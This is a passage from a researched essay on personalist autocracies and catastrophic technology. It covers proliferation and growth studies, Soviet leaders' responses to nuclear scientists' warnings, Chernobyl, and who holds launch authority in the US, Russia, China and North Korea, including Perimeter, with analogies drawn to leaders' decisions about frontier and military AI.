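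The mechanism in these studies could also apply to AI. A leader who believes that advanced AI protects the country from retaliation might take military risks that the technology does not justify, and in a personalist regime nobody could insist on testing that belief. No study has examined whether this happens.

### Is it the regime or the person?

Researchers cannot assign leaders to regimes at random, and people who seize power by force may have been inclined to take risks long before they governed. Fuhrmann and a co-author (2015) reported that former rebels are especially prone to seek nuclear weapons once in power. They argue this is because people who have fought against a state care a great deal about national independence and trust allies less. Many personalist leaders came to power through coups, revolutions or civil wars, so some of the apparent effect of the regime may come from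 the leader's past.

These findings apply to Xi, Putin and Kim Jong Un, who will make decisions on frontier AI, if the absence of constraint explains personalist leaders' dangerous choices. They apply less if the leader's past explains them, because none of the three fought his way to power. Xi rose through the party, Boris Yeltsin chose Putin as his successor, and Kim inherited his position. The comparisons cannot fully separate these explanations, because Weeks's theory predicts that personalist regimes will have both risk-taking leaders and weak constraints.

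Institutions may matter more than a leader's temperament. *When personalism matters* finds a difference between types of regime, and it cites an earlier finding that a leader's personal hawkishness made no difference to how often latent states started disputes. This is limited evidence, since the first result is fragile and the second is a single null result.

Danger may also lead to personalism. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of civil conflict temporarily changes what a regime's elites want and are able to do, which gives the dictator an opening to gather more power. The article is about conflict inside a country, but if foreign threats have the same effect, a state with hostile neighbours could become more personalist and also seek nuclear weapons, without personalism being the reason it seeks them. Way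 and Weeks reduce this problem by adjusting for the number of neighbours, but that number is a rough measure of how threatened a leader feels.

### Do personalist regimes perform worse in general?

Nuclear programmes and military disputes are rare, but nearly every country has a growth rate every year, so Blattman and colleagues have thousands of observations in the January 2026 revision of their study. From 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in autocracies with working institutions, and 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies. One extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country's income 64 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

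Simple averages could reflect the kinds of countries that end up with personalist leaders, so the researchers also estimate an equation for the logarithm of income per person, y, in each country and year:

y = βₐA + βₚP + income in the previous four years + country effect + year effect

A is 1 for any autocracy, and P is 1 only for a personalist one. So βₐ is the gap between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and βₚ is the additional gap between personalist and institutionalised autocracies. The equation includes past income so that economic slumps, which often come just before a change of regime, are not attributed to the new regime.

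The estimated difference between democracies and autocracies with working institutions (βₐ) is never clearly different from zero. The estimate for personalism (βₚ) depends on how one measures personalism.

| Measure of personalism | Estimated gap in income per person, first year | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's hold on offices and freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
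| Absence of government bodies that can block policy | −0.9% | Yes |
| Fixed regime label from Geddes and colleagues | −0.6% | No |
| Yearly index from the same team | +0.1% | No |
| Weak formal limits on the executive | +0.1% | No |
| Concentration of power in the executive | +0.2% | No |

Wherever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes account for the difference. But their slower growth is clear on only two of the six measures, and it is absent on the yearly index. When the researchers switch to other income data, they usually do find slower growth using the fixed label. Rule by one leader probably slows growth, by an uncertain amount that may be as much as a percentage point.

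The causes of slow growth in personalist regimes are even less certain. When personalism is measured by the leader's hold on offices, these regimes have lower private investment, lower productivity and more riots, but no shortfall in public investment. When it is measured by whether other bodies can block the leader, they have lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and more civil war. Blattman and colleagues list incompetent subordinates and fearful advisers among the possible reasons for slow growth, but none of their tests isolates the quality of advice. Their results fit the theory that loyal circles make worse decisions, but they would fit equally well if advisers were excellent and investors feared that the leader would seize their property.

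### What carries over to AI?

Most states never try to build a nuclear weapon, and those that do face sanctions. Building frontier AI carries no such stigma, and American companies lead it. It is therefore not very useful to ask whether a personalist leader would be more likely to start building AI in general. The question is more useful for particular dangerous projects that colleagues or foreign governments would object to, such as weapons that select their own targets or AI systems built for mass disruption.

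Way and Weeks's argument about constraints applies almost unchanged to such projects, because a leader who can ignore objections to a nuclear programme can ignore objections to these too. Their argument about coups applies in part, because autonomous weapons, like a nuclear bomb, could give a leader military strength without a powerful officer corps, but the engineers who controlled the weapons might become a new threat to the leader.

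Way and Weeks's estimate of 2.5 should not be applied to AI, because it comes from at most 17 decisions, and classifying two or three differently could change it noticeably. They do not count Iran as personalist even under Ayatollah Khomeini, for example, though they acknowledge that many scholars would. The evidence does support the claim that personalist regimes are more likely to attempt a dangerous project when it promises to make the leader safer, but it is too thin to show how much more likely.

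Personalist leaders' tendency to start nuclear weapons programs and not finish them is the finding least likely to carry over to AI. The programs in Iraq and Libya failed because weakened states had to run complicated projects in secret, and nobody outside could tell whether the work was going well. Companies build much frontier AI, and their customers, competitors and published test scores soon show whether a model is any good. A leader can take over a working system whose development the state never had to manage. The same problems would return if the leader insisted on building military AI in secret state laboratories, but even those could start from a company's model.

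Blattman and colleagues' work points to an earlier obstacle. If private investors hold back where a leader can take what they build, a personalist regime may have fewer strong AI companies to draw on. That fits Russia but not China, perhaps because Chinese companies developed under the more institutionalised leadership before Xi.

A leader can tell from the market whether a company's AI system works, but not whether it would behave dangerously once connected to a military network. That takes inspectors who understand the technology and can safely report bad news, and Hussein had none. Poor oversight helped keep a weapon out of the leader's hands in Iraq and Libya, but a leader with equally poor oversight of AI could still receive a system that works well enough to deploy.

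## How did Soviet leaders treat their nuclear scientists' warnings?

Over forty years, several Soviet physicists, among the best in the world, told the country's leaders things they did not want to hear, whereas nobody could safely tell Saddam Hussein that his nuclear programme was failing.

The Soviet record also allows a comparison of leaders within one state. The Communist Party, the Academy of Sciences and a closed nuclear industry existed under all of them, but the leaders' power differed. Stalin, whose rule Way and Weeks classify as personalist, could dismiss or kill any official. Nikita Khrushchev had to defeat rivals to reach the top, and his colleagues removed him in 1964. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, also had to work with a party leadership. If personalism were the main reason leaders ignore experts, Stalin should have ignored them more than the other two did. The comparison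 is rough, because there are only a few episodes and the weapons became far more dangerous between the first and the last.

### Kapitsa and Stalin, 1945–46

In 1934, after thirteen years at Cambridge, Pyotr Kapitsa visited home and the Soviet government refused to let him leave. By 1945 he had won two Stalin Prizes. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb and put Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of it. Kapitsa joined Beria's committee and was soon unhappy there.

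A 1990 review in The New York Review of Books of the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa's published letters describes his complaints to Stalin about Beria, who oversaw the atomic bomb project. On 3 October 1945, Kapitsa wrote that Beria did not respect scientists, who deserved the standing that the patriarch of the church had once had beside the emperor, and asked to leave the project. On 25 November he wrote again, complaining that the project's committee was following the American path when it should have been looking for a cheaper and quicker one. He said that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score, and in a postscript he asked Stalin to let Beria see the letter.

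In November 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin criticizing Beria's leadership of the atomic bomb project, and asked him to show Beria the letter. Stalin did, and Beria asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him," Stalin replied. In April 1946 Stalin wrote to Kapitsa that his letters were instructive and that they might meet some time, but they never did. A special commission condemned an industrial process Kapitsa had invented for making oxygen, and in August 1946 Stalin dismissed him from his own institute. Kapitsa did his research at his country house until after Stalin's death.

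Kapitsa did not warn Stalin about the danger of nuclear weapons. His letters do not support the story, which spread in the West, that he refused to build the bomb on moral grounds. His advice against copying the Americans may not have been good, because copying was a sensible choice for a leader in a hurry. The historian David Holloway writes in a 1994 bulletin of the Cold War International History Project that Soviet scientists based their first bomb on a stolen description of the American one, and it worked in 1949.

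The episode is better evidence of how Stalin handled criticism. He read it, passed it to Beria, the man it criticised, and used the quarrel to remind him who was in charge. Stalin was also concerned about loyalty. In January 1946, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, met Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Kurchatov's notes of the meeting record doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the motherland. He also noted that Stalin wanted to build on "a Russian scale" without worrying about cost, the opposite of what Kapitsa had proposed.

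Even under Stalin, physicists sometimes seem to have got their way. In June 1952 a navy newspaper attacked Einstein's theories as reactionary, a common first step towards a purge. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, eleven physicists, most of them senior, wrote to Beria that December that atomic technology depended on relativity and quantum theory. A purge would therefore have threatened technology the state badly wanted, which gave Stalin and Beria good reason to listen. No purge of physics followed, but Stalin died three months after the letter, so it is unclear whether the letter or his death prevented one.

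### The paper on the end of life on Earth, 1954

After Stalin's death, power passed to a group of leaders who were wary of one another. Georgy Malenkov headed the government, Khrushchev ran the party, and Molotov kept foreign policy. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific.

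At the end of that month, Kurchatov and three other senior physicists, Abram Alikhanov, Isaak Kikoin and A. P. Vinogradov, finished a draft article on the danger of nuclear war. Alikhanov had been one of the four whose loyalty came up at the 1946 meeting. Yuri Smirnov, a former weapons physicist, and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe the draft in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin. On the surface it rebutted President Eisenhower's proposal to share nuclear material for peaceful uses, but its main argument was that there was practically no defence against hydrogen bombs and that exploding about a hundred of them would make life impossible everywhere on Earth. The physicists called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent the draft to Khrushchev on 1 April, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov, and suggested publishing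 it under the names of well-known scientists who did not work on weapons.

The figure of a hundred bombs was a guess, and later research does not support a number that low. At a summit in Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. But the Soviet leadership cared less about the number than about the physicists' conclusion that nobody would win a future war, which contradicted the party doctrine that socialism would.

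Malenkov had already made the same point in a public speech on 12 March, when he warned that a war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. This was news to Russians, according to TIME's *THE COLD WAR*, because their leaders had always told them that only capitalism would perish. Smirnov and Zubok think that Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably given Malenkov the gist of the physicists' argument beforehand. That is an inference, since the physicists finished their draft more than two weeks after the speech. News that the American test had forced unplanned evacuations broke the day before Malenkov spoke, and that alone may have alarmed him.

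One or both of Malenkov's rivals, Khrushchev and Molotov, presumably vetoed the article. In April, after they had criticised him at a Central Committee meeting, Malenkov said that any atomic attack by the West would lead to the collapse of capitalism. At another meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev called Malenkov's March speech "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die. "It would be better to supply everyone with coffins now," he said. Malenkov lost his post as head of government in February.

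Khrushchev then adopted much of the view he had condemned. At Geneva that summer, Zhukov told Eisenhower that he favoured abolishing nuclear weapons. Smirnov and Zubok assume Zhukov was speaking with Khrushchev's consent. In 1956 a party congress replaced the doctrine that a new world war was inevitable with one of peaceful coexistence. It is unclear whether Khrushchev had believed his criticism in 1955 or only wanted to bring Malenkov down.

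Divided power did not help the physicists in 1954, because any of the three leaders could obstruct the others and each had a reason to attack whoever first accepted unwelcome news. A leader without rivals could have accepted the warning at once, but could have rejected it just as easily.

### Sakharov and Khrushchev, 1958–63

Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, gradually came to oppose nuclear testing. A test in November 1955 killed a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast that the bombs should explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, answered with an obscene joke. Sakharov took this to mean that the people who made the weapons would have no say in their use. Russia's launch procedures still give them no say.

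In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write an article against a "clean" bomb that the Americans were developing, which would leave less radioactive debris. Sakharov found that even a clean bomb does lasting harm, because the explosion produces radioactive carbon, which remains in the atmosphere and in living things for thousands of years. He assumed that no dose of radiation is completely safe, so tiny doses to billions of people add up. He estimated that each megaton would cause 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. In his memoirs, the figure for nuclear tests in general is up to 10,000.

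At the lower rate, a 50-megaton test would kill 330,000 people worldwide over about 8,000 years, or about 41 a year. Doctors could not trace any of these deaths to the test, which made them easy for a leader to discount.

Khrushchev used this work when it suited him. On 31 March 1958 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. Sakharov wrote a popular version of his article, and Khrushchev personally approved it that June. It appeared as propaganda against American testing in a magazine for foreign readers, and Soviet readers could not get it.

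The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned, and Khrushchev ordered his scientists to prepare to resume. In September Sakharov took a plan to Kurchatov, the one man he thought might change Khrushchev's mind. A page of Sakharov's memoirs, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), lists its five points:

- The Soviet Union should not test within a year of Khrushchev's announcement, since the Americans and British had said that a year was all they needed.
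- Designers should change the devices awaiting a test so that the armed forces could, in principle, deploy them without one.
- The government should drop the rule that it could not adopt an untested device.
- It should invest heavily in computers, so that calculation could replace many tests.
- It should develop experiments that imitated parts of an explosion.

Along with his warning, Sakharov offered the state a way to keep its arsenal without testing, using much the same methods that nuclear powers later came to rely on. Kurchatov agreed with him and, though ill, flew to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday. Khrushchev refused. Sakharov did not know the details of the conversation, but heard that Khrushchev had been extremely displeased and never trusted Kurchatov again. Testing resumed on 30 September. By November all three nuclear powers had completed their planned tests and stopped,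 and the pause lasted almost three years.

Khrushchev told nuclear scientists at a Kremlin meeting on 10 July 1961 that the Soviet Union would end its moratorium on nuclear tests. The decision was not open to discussion, and only Sakharov objected openly. He passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and would damage the disarmament talks. Over dinner, Khrushchev spoke about the note for half an hour, growing red in the face. He said that the Soviet Union had to act from a position of strength, that scientists should leave politics to the specialists, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

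Sakharov went back to work and helped design the bomb of at least 50 megatons that exploded over the Arctic on 30 October, the largest human-made explosion. The design allowed for 100 megatons, but Sakharov decided to halve it, according to sakharov.space. The following March, Khrushchev embraced him and pinned a third Hero of Socialist Labour medal on him. Stalin had taken Kapitsa's institute away from him for a lesser offence.

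Khrushchev gave the same reasons for testing to people whose careers he did not control. He defended the tests to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as a response to Western threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). In a letter to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, summarised in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 65332*, he blamed NATO's military preparations. So his anger at Sakharov probably did not come only from wounded pride. He had heard the argument, weighed it against the Berlin crisis and the American lead in weapons, and rejected it, and better access for scientists would not have changed his mind.

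In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a nuclear test that he thought was technically pointless, because another laboratory had just tested a nearly identical device. He telephoned Khrushchev, but the call did not stop the test. Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, then moved the test several hours earlier so that Sakharov could not interfere.

The next attempt succeeded. In the spring of 1963 Viktor Adamsky, a physicist in Sakharov's group, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while still allowing them underground. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor from abroad, and disagreement about inspections had held up a full ban. Adamsky drafted a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the Soviet leadership quickly. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed such a ban, and on 5 August the Soviet Union,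 the United States and Britain signed the treaty.

The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with persuading the leadership, but this may overstate his influence. Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban when Eisenhower suggested one years earlier. After that refusal and before the treaty, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. The memorandum seems to have reached Khrushchev when he was looking for an agreement, and it gave him one that avoided the dispute over inspections.

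### Velikhov and Gorbachev, 1983–87

The fusion physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had a much easier time. He had reviewed schemes for space-based missile defence for the government and knew their weaknesses. In 1983 he founded a committee of Soviet scientists that discussed arms control with American colleagues, much as some Chinese and Western scientists now meet to discuss AI. According to an article in Physics Today, talks between the two countries' scientists helped persuade Moscow to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, before Gorbachev took power.

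In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain and became his close adviser. Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and on 6 August he began a unilateral halt to nuclear tests. He planned to continue it until the end of the year but extended it through 1986. In October 1985 Velikhov suggested that private groups could set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Roald Sagdeev was Velikhov's colleague, and Frank von Hippel and Thomas Cochran, both American physicists, took part in what followed.

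At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that the Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, place seismometers around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. Velikhov also arranged an international scientists' conference in Moscow that month, including a session with Gorbachev, to show Soviet leaders that the world had noticed their moratorium on nuclear tests, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). The seismologists brought their first recordings from the test site, which showed earthquakes but no explosions. The scientists urged Gorbachev to extend the moratorium beyond its next deadline, 6 August, according to the news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (Papers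 Past), and he did.

A similar idea had come up 25 years earlier. The American chemist Linus Pauling wrote to Khrushchev while visiting Moscow in December 1961, suggesting that he invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet scientists (Oregon State University, 1961). The two were already in contact, as Khrushchev had written to Pauling that October.

The moratorium had sources besides Velikhov. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that an American research group, the Center for Defense Information, had proposed a worldwide test ban the year before, and that Gorbachev was courting anti-nuclear activists in the West. Velikhov's influence is easier to see in the foreign seismometers, which addressed the American objection that nobody could verify a ban. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

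### Hard to enter, quick to act?

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to explain Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that foreign scientists and activists at times had a crucial influence because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He argued that a new idea has few ways into a centralised state, since lower officials cannot act on it and there is no opposition party to take it up, so its supporters must win over someone near the top. But once the leader adopts the idea, the state carries it out quickly because few people can block it.

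| Idea | How it reached the leader | What happened if the leader adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Give scientists more authority over the bomb project, 1945 | Kapitsa's letters, which Stalin read | Not adopted |
| Nuclear war would end life on Earth, 1954 | Draft article, sent by a minister | New party doctrine by 1956, after Khrushchev had defeated Malenkov |
| Replace tests with calculation, 1958 | Kurchatov's visit to Khrushchev | Not adopted |
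| Do not resume testing, 1961 | Sakharov's note at a meeting | Not adopted |
| Ban all but underground tests, 1963 | Memorandum, with Sakharov's help | Treaty signed 34 days after Khrushchev proposed it |
| Let foreigners monitor the test site, 1986 | Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev | Approval in a weekend, equipment on site within about two months |

Gorbachev did not need a legislative vote to pause Soviet nuclear tests. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to restrict American tests as long as the Soviet Union held back, but it took six more years to win enough support in the Senate. A single leader could also resume testing quickly, as Khrushchev did when he ended a pause of almost three years by announcing his decision to a roomful of scientists.

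The first half of Evangelista's argument fits these cases less well. All six ideas reached the leader, most of them within weeks. Getting him to agree was harder, and depended on whether the idea served something he already wanted. Evangelista wrote mainly about foreigners, who needed a go-between such as Velikhov, while Kapitsa, Kurchatov and Sakharov were famous insiders whose work the state could not do without. The record is also biased, because these warnings survive in letters and memoirs written by eminent people. If a junior engineer's report stopped on a minister's desk, historians may never hear of it, so the table probably makes access look easier than it was.

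Scholars also disagree about how much ideas mattered. Abrams's (2001) review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* contrasts the book's account with the popular belief that Ronald Reagan's hard line brought down the Soviet empire. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that dozens of elaborate studies trace the influence of ideas on Soviet policy, while only a few bare accounts examine the economic pressure on Moscow. The work of Velikhov's committee gives some support to both explanations. The committee advised against copying Reagan's missile defence programme and recommended much cheaper countermeasures, but Gorbachev already needed to save money.

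The evidence on personalist rule is mixed, because sharing power did more to protect scientists than to get their advice accepted. Speaking up became much safer after Stalin. Kapitsa lost his institute and nearly his life under Stalin, whereas Sakharov was later reprimanded but still received a medal. But Khrushchev, who shared more power than Stalin, rejected his physicists' advice just as firmly in 1958 and 1961.

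### Chernobyl and secrecy

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Specialists had known for years about one of the flaws that caused the explosion: an emergency shutdown could cause a surge of power. Operators slow a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. In this design, each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators inserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds.

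Engineers measured this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design institute told other stations that it intended to limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never imposed the limit, as an International Atomic Energy Agency advisory group noted in its 1992 reassessment of the accident. The operators on duty at Chernobyl did not know of the danger. During a test, they withdrew nearly all the rods and then pressed the shutdown button.

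One-man rule does not explain the Chernobyl accident well. Gorbachev had been in office for thirteen months, and the reactors dated from the Brezhnev years, when the Soviet Union was a harsh autocracy with working institutions. The engineers were competent, and nobody had picked them for personal loyalty to the leader. They lacked the means or the will to pass on what they knew to the operators in the control room, whereas every warning in the table above went to the Kremlin. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev was no help with that. Kapitsa had written to Khrushchev, Brezhnev and other officials about the danger of accidents at nuclear power stations, but an operator could not have learned from such a general warning when the shutdown button was unsafe.

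Secrecy is a better explanation. The nuclear industry grew out of the weapons project, which Holloway describes as so compartmentalised that very few people had an overall view of it. Gorbachev himself blamed secrecy, complaining to the Politburo that the industry kept everything from the Central Committee, though he had an obvious reason to say after the disaster that nobody had told him. Smirnov and Zubok are sceptical because a department of the Central Committee had supervised the nuclear complex for decades. They compare his complaint to one from 1953, when Stalin's heirs accused the fallen Beria of hiding the hydrogen bomb test from them.

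Secrecy and personalism are partly connected. The Soviet nuclear industry developed its habits of secrecy under Stalin and Beria, and a leader who fears rivals has his own reasons to keep experts apart. But the American bomb project was compartmentalised too, and the Soviet habits outlasted Stalin by more than thirty years. With AI, secrecy could also keep the officers who operate a military system from learning of a fault its engineers have found, even if the leader has read the engineers' report.

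## Who can launch nuclear weapons, and would one leader hand that choice to a machine?

Governments have spent decades working out who gives the order to use nuclear weapons, who must carry it out, and what happens if an enemy kills the leader first. At least one also designed a machine that could have fired the weapons without a human decision. Of all catastrophic choices, launching nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for the choices leaders now face over AI.

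### Who gives the order, and who could refuse?

| | Who gives the order | Who must act on it | Who could refuse | If the leader dies first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | The Pentagon's command centre, then launch crews | Officers who judge the order illegal, though nobody has a veto | The vice-president takes over; commanders could once retaliate on their own |
| Russia | The president | The General Staff, then launch crews | For a first strike, probably the defence minister | Command centres can launch if the president authorised it beforehand |
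| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Probably the joint staff and the missile forces | Not public | Not public |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | A command body that he appoints, then missile units | Nobody, under the law | Under the law, a strike follows automatically |

No law requires an American president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike. The Pentagon's command centre checks a code that proves the president's identity and sends the order to crews who train to carry it out within minutes. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that officers could refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

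Sole authority, the power of one person to order a launch without anyone's consent, can exist outside personalist rule. An American president has it, although Congress, courts and elections constrain the president on most other matters. Congress can also remove a president, but not in the half hour that a missile takes to arrive.

Russia is far more personalist than the United States, but its launch system has a check that the American one lacks. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter from about 2001, explains that the command system will not pass on a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from early-warning satellites or radars. To strike first, the president and the defence minister would have to tell the central command post to generate that signal manually. The military leadership can therefore stop a president from starting a nuclear war alone.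 But Putin chooses the defence minister, and a minister who owes him the job would find it hard to refuse. The chapter also relies on a few unclassified reports, and the system may have changed since.

Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, pointed out that the American and Russian presidents had less physical control over nuclear weapons than most people suppose. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that both militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, so a president's sole authority depended on officers obeying the rules.

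China publishes much less about who can launch its nuclear weapons. The party's Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces, but outsiders do not know whether Xi could order a launch without the agreement of its other members, or whether he would also need approval from the party's top political committee.

North Korea's revised constitution names Kim as commander of the nuclear forces through his post as chairman of the State Affairs Commission. The government put the text online in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) reports that the country's assembly can no longer remove Kim from the chairmanship.

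Kim's orders may still pass through several people. An unnamed source told The Washington Times (2024) that a message from Kim to a missile unit goes separately through a political commissar, a military officer and a security officer, and that all three versions have to match. This protects Kim against a disloyal officer, but it delays the launch of missiles that North Korea built to fire quickly.

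### The dilemma between control and delegation

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to work whenever the leader orders a launch and never otherwise, but these aims conflict. If only the leader can order a launch, an enemy can hope to disable the whole arsenal by killing that one person in a decapitation strike. If officers can launch without the leader, killing the leader achieves much less, but an officer might launch by mistake or use the weapons as leverage in a coup.

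The conflict is worst for a personalist leader, who has the most to fear from officers and whose government would be least able to function after the leader's death. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes five ways Kim could deal with it.

| Model | How a launch could happen without Kim | Main danger for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders receive an order that he prepared in advance | Enemies have a strong reason to target him |
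| Devolution | A named successor takes command | The successor becomes a rival, or decides not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Kim decides to launch, and officers settle the details | He decides too late, or too early out of fear |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch if they lose contact with him | An officer launches by mistake, and people see that others can make the decision |
| Hybrid | Commanders control battlefield weapons, and Kim keeps the long-range ones | The dangers of delegation, limited to a few elite units |

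The arsenal's growth makes the choice harder. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea had 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with material for 7 to 18 more each year. Han also describes exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases and ports. Kelly (2026), in *Who Will Control North Korean Nuclear Weapons in a Conflict?*, argues that battlefield nuclear weapons are of little use unless commanders in the field can fire them, and that Kim will not want to share that power. An article in 19FortyFive adds that poorly paid commanders might be tempted to sell a weapon.

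Automation looks like a way out. A machine cannot join a coup, and it can outlast the leader. It also does not have to be very reliable to deter an attack. Suppose that killing the leader is worth G to an enemy, that nuclear retaliation would cost the enemy C, and that the enemy thinks retaliation would follow with probability r. The attack is worthwhile only if

G > r × C

If retaliation would harm the attacker twenty times as much as killing the leader would benefit it, a perceived chance of retaliation (r) of just over 5 percent is enough to deter the attack. When only the leader can order a launch, r may be close to zero. The leader can raise r by building a machine that retaliates automatically, or by announcing one and leaving the attacker unsure whether it exists. A public promise of automatic retaliation is therefore weak evidence that the machine exists.

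### What did Perimeter automate?

Perimeter is the Soviet and now Russian system that Western writers call the "Dead Hand". Blair described how it worked in an exercise on 13 November 1984. The Soviet General Staff sent a special radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and the station could then act without further orders. It sent a launch order to a communications rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. In a war, Blair wrote, instruments would detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in contact with the General Staff. Apart from a small team carrying out "mechanical procedures", everything was automatic.

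The 2001 chapter disagrees on the most important point. In the original plan, the leader could switch the system on in a crisis, and it would launch the rockets unless someone stopped it within a set time. The planners rejected that version because they might not be able to stop the process once it had started. By all indications, according to the chapter, the Soviet Union never deployed it. People in a command centre have to order the rockets to launch, and they can do so without the leader only under three conditions:

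- The equipment confirms that contact with the leader is lost.
- Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
- The leader gave authorisation beforehand, probably early in the crisis.

The rockets can then launch missiles in silos without any action by the missile crews, so Perimeter automates the delivery of the order but not the decision. The chapter draws mainly on Blair's fuller 1995 book, so it is better read as a refinement of his 1993 article than as a rival account. West Hawaii Today (2012) also describes a handful of duty officers in buried concrete bunkers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The article is about Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command and visited the bunkers in the early 1980s.

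*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) discusses interviews that raise the possibility that Perimeter needed no human approval, though some interviewees doubted that the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it. RAND describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders, and lists a false alarm in it as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war. The rockets and sensors are well documented, and on balance the evidence suggests that a person still has to give the final order. Perimeter applies fixed rules to simple signals, and none of these accounts mentions AI.

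Because the leader must switch such a system on, it can be left off outside a crisis, which lowers the chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a fully automatic version had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of firing by mistake. The chance of a mistaken launch would be about 31 percent if the system stayed on for a year (1 − 0.999^365), but about 1 percent if the leader switched it on only for a ten-day crisis. The real daily risk is unknown, and would probably be higher in a crisis, when sensors have more to misread.

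The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich called this utter stupidity, because such a system deters only an enemy who knows about it.

### What does North Korea's law commit it to?

North Korea, by contrast, published its threat. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the law of September 2022 reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to Kim. But if an attack endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Davenport reads this as a reply to American and South Korean exercises that simulated a decapitation strike.

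Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses argues that North Korea will probably try to build something like Perimeter in the long term, but that it would be a stretch to read the clause as delegation. Lee describes the country's early-warning system as weak, and a machine that retaliates needs good sensors more than a human does. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quotes analyst Ankit Panda, who thinks the wording may mean a senior official would authorise the strike.

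The 2022 study in 38 North takes a position between these. The law also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution, so people remain involved. The study predicts an order prepared in advance, with set launch sites and targets, that surviving officials would pass on without reconsidering. This reading fits the law's wording best. If the study is right, "automatically" describes how the officials must behave and no machine makes the choice, but nobody would have the job of checking whether the attack was real.

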